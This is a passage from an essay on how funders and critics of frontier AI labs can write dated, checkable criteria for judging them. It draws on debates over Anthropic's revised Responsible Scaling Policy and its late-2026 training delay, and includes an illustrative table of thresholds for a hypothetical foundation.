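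If he is right, a rule meant to restrain the company's judgment gave it a new incentive for motivated reasoning. But this is mainly an argument for having someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, since the company has a stake in the answer.

Karnofsky's other argument is stronger. He thought that pausing alone would often be a mistake even if the finding was correct, because competitors would carry on and people who saw no clear danger would think Anthropic alarmist. Having an outside judge make the finding would not solve this problem. He did not rule out a unilateral pause, but thought the company should not commit itself to one. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of his post pointed out that he had once written a report in favour of if-then commitments, so this was a substantial change of mind, and he took much of the responsibility for it.

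He also credited the old policy with pushing many teams at Anthropic to work on blocking jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give forbidden help. He believed it worked there because the goal was ambitious but achievable, whereas nobody knew how to meet the later requirements.

The timing of some revisions looks bad. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. In May 2025, the same month it put its next level of security into force, the company had decided that this level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Both changes have decent explanations. Karnofsky had started pushing for the 2026 rewrite a year earlier, and he thought that stopping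 such insiders was unrealistic in the time available. Still, the timing is also what we would expect from a company that changed its rules because its models were reaching them.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the rules later. But he thought the company had broken promises people had relied on, and compared this with the earlier dispute over whether it had promised not to push the frontier. Habryka thought the old policy had been unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable. Hubinger replied that he had only said the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. He had also predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause at some point. By April, a prediction market on this stood at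 about 0%.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not keep, and they had doubted that it would ever pause anyway. They still worried that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Most of these people agree that Anthropic should not have paused just because of its old policy. The policy failed as a promise, but writing it down was still useful because anyone can compare the old text with the new one and see what the company gave up. Much of the evidence in the dispute about the frontier was private conversation, and people still argue about whether Anthropic ever made a commitment.

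Some of the new roadmap's goals are easier to check than the old thresholds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October. This goal has an indicator, a threshold and a date, but Anthropic assessed its own performance, and failure would have had few consequences.

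### The delay of November 2026 and the critics' own tests

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei described the delay as proactive, not a response to an incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He said he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This condition sets a date but doesn't define satisfactory progress, which Anthropic will judge for itself.

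In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise. He may well mean it, but he did not say what would change the company's mind, so nobody can tell how close it is to stopping.

Amodei's most specific commitment was that, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. But an evaluator with access to the company's records could at least check whether Anthropic waits the full 14 days.

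The 14-day waiting period may also matter more than the six-week delay, which got the headlines. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used his group's forecasting model to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. If the company kept the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. These figures depend heavily on the model, but they suggest that the length of the delay may be the wrong measure for a backer to use.

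Critics should also set criteria in advance. In April Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". This was good practice, and more than most critics do, but he did not say how long or how costly the pause had to be. Six weeks may not count as extended, though someone could argue that it is a long time in this industry. A stated minimum, such as three months, would have settled that question. The pause may also not have been costly enough, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect it to cost much.

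Yudkowsky asked people to recognise that he had been right to call the RSP empty. One reader of Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong said he would gladly do so, but asked where Yudkowsky had made that claim in advance. Yudkowsky also asked people to judge only by how things end up, not by promises or arguable signs of hope along the way. This rule is reasonable if he also ignores arguable signs of doom.

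### Predictions that could prove a critic wrong

In March 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried about Anthropic's staff funding the company's overseers. The writer listed three things that would happen within five years if the worry was right. Money from Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding. Groups that had recommended binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than average. METR's budget would grow more slowly than the budgets of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR found substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

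The writer also said the worry would be shown to be mistaken if more than half of AI safety funding came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. Few people in these arguments give numbers and a date, let alone say what would show they were wrong.

The predictions could still be disputed. If 42% of the money came from Anthropic shares and 55% from outside the industry, the writer's first prediction would be right, but the criteria for being wrong overall would also be partly met. The writer admitted not knowing the current percentages, so how large a change 40% would be is unclear. The prediction about METR may not test the worry, because METR refuses donations from employees of frontier labs to protect its independence, and this could slow its growth.

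The writer called these rough hypotheses, not clean tests, and they don't cover what anyone should do in 2031. A donor who shared the worry could turn one into a criterion, for example by deciding to stop giving to any evaluator that gets more than a fifth of its income from lab employees.

### An illustrative set of criteria

The table below gives criteria for a hypothetical foundation that, in January 2027, owns shares in a frontier lab, sends an observer to its board meetings and recommends jobs there. The criteria and thresholds are illustrations, not recommendations for any real backer. Outsiders of the kind suggested above for a review of the 2017 grant should judge whether the thresholds have been met.

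| Indicator | Threshold | Date | Judge | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that the lab changed because of the observer | Fewer than two in 2027 | 31 January 2028 | A reviewer who can read the board papers | Give up the observer's place |
| Safety rules loosened within three months of a model coming near them | Two in any 12 months | End of each quarter | Three experts on safety rules, by majority | Stop recommending jobs at the lab |
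| Evidence withheld from a second evaluator | Any evidence behind a main conclusion | 30 June 2027 | The second evaluator | Withdraw public praise |
| How much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of the lab | Median estimate above six months | 31 December 2027 | Ten forecasters, half of them chosen by critics | Sell half the shares |
| A delay that the lab chose for safety | At least three months, costing 5% of yearly revenue | 31 December 2027 | An accounting firm that does not work for the lab | Double joint funding of safety research |

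Each unfavourable result leads to only one limited step, because any of these tests could give a false alarm. Suppose each of the four tests that can count against the lab has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year when the lab is behaving well. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A foundation that cut all ties after a single bad result would probably abandon a good lab within two years.

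Including the delay lets the foundation raise its opinion of the lab as well as lower it. Anthropic's six-week delay would not have met this threshold, but a longer one might.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 would arguably have triggered the rule about loosened requirements, since it came nine months after the change in May 2025. This is weak evidence for the rule, because it is easy to write a criterion that fits cases one already knows. A fairer test would apply the rule to labs whose revisions its author has not studied.

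Estimating how much the lab has sped up AI is the hardest part. The forecasters' answers might range from no effect to three years. If the foundation commits to using the median, it will have decided whose judgment to trust before it knows what they think, though the median may still be wrong. Otherwise it could read all ten answers and be persuaded by the forecaster whose answer it likes most.

Individuals can write criteria too. Carlsmith was ready to leave Anthropic if he could not write publicly, which was a start. A researcher considering a job at a lab could write half a page on what would convince her that the lab had become harmful, and give it to a friend who thinks she should not take the job.

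These criteria would guide a backer's future support, but they would not show whether her past support was net positive.

### Changing circumstances, gaming and amendments

Karnofsky objects to rigid commitments mainly because AI changes quickly, so people who make them may have to do something foolish later. He has very little confidence that he could specify when a unilateral pause would be right, because that depends on the politics of the time and on what evidence other people would find convincing. Someone writing criteria for OpenAI in 2017 could not have foreseen ChatGPT, and might have written mostly about risks that never mattered.

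However, a criterion only sets a default. A backer can depart from it if she publishes her reasons before she acts, and she can write new criteria every year to keep them from becoming badly out of date. How strictly she should follow them depends on whether her ignorance when she wrote them is a bigger problem than her bias when she has to decide. Ignorance may well be the bigger problem for a lab planning safeguards for models several generations away, but bias is probably worse for a shareholder who will decide next year whether to sell a stake that may have doubled in value by then.

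People can also game an indicator once they know somebody is using it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a lab knows that a foundation counts the decisions its observer has changed, the lab can propose bad ideas just so it can withdraw them when the observer objects. Karnofsky similarly warns that staff who find a safety rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

The judge should therefore be free to say that the lab has met a criterion in name only. The foundation could also keep some of its criteria secret by giving a dated copy to a third party, who would publish it after the decision. This would prevent the lab from gaming those criteria and the foundation from quietly changing them. Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks a unilateral pause would be right, and says he may adapt it for publication. Giving a copy to someone outside Anthropic now would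 have little downside for him, and would let readers later compare his views with the ones he recorded in advance.

The people who write criteria can usually rewrite them too. Anthropic's current policy lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after the rewrite in February. In 2024 Anthropic reported finishing one round of tests three days late, and it extended the three-month testing interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The company has also tightened the rules. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

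Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, since the February version took a year of hard work. That may be a real obstacle, but it is internal, so outsiders cannot tell how strong it is. A better safeguard would be to have amendments take effect only after the next dated decision, and to have whoever makes them report the result under the old wording as well. For example, if the couple in the village decide in May that walks matter more to them than friends, they can write that down for next year. In June they should still tell each other that they have made no friends, even if they then choose to stay.
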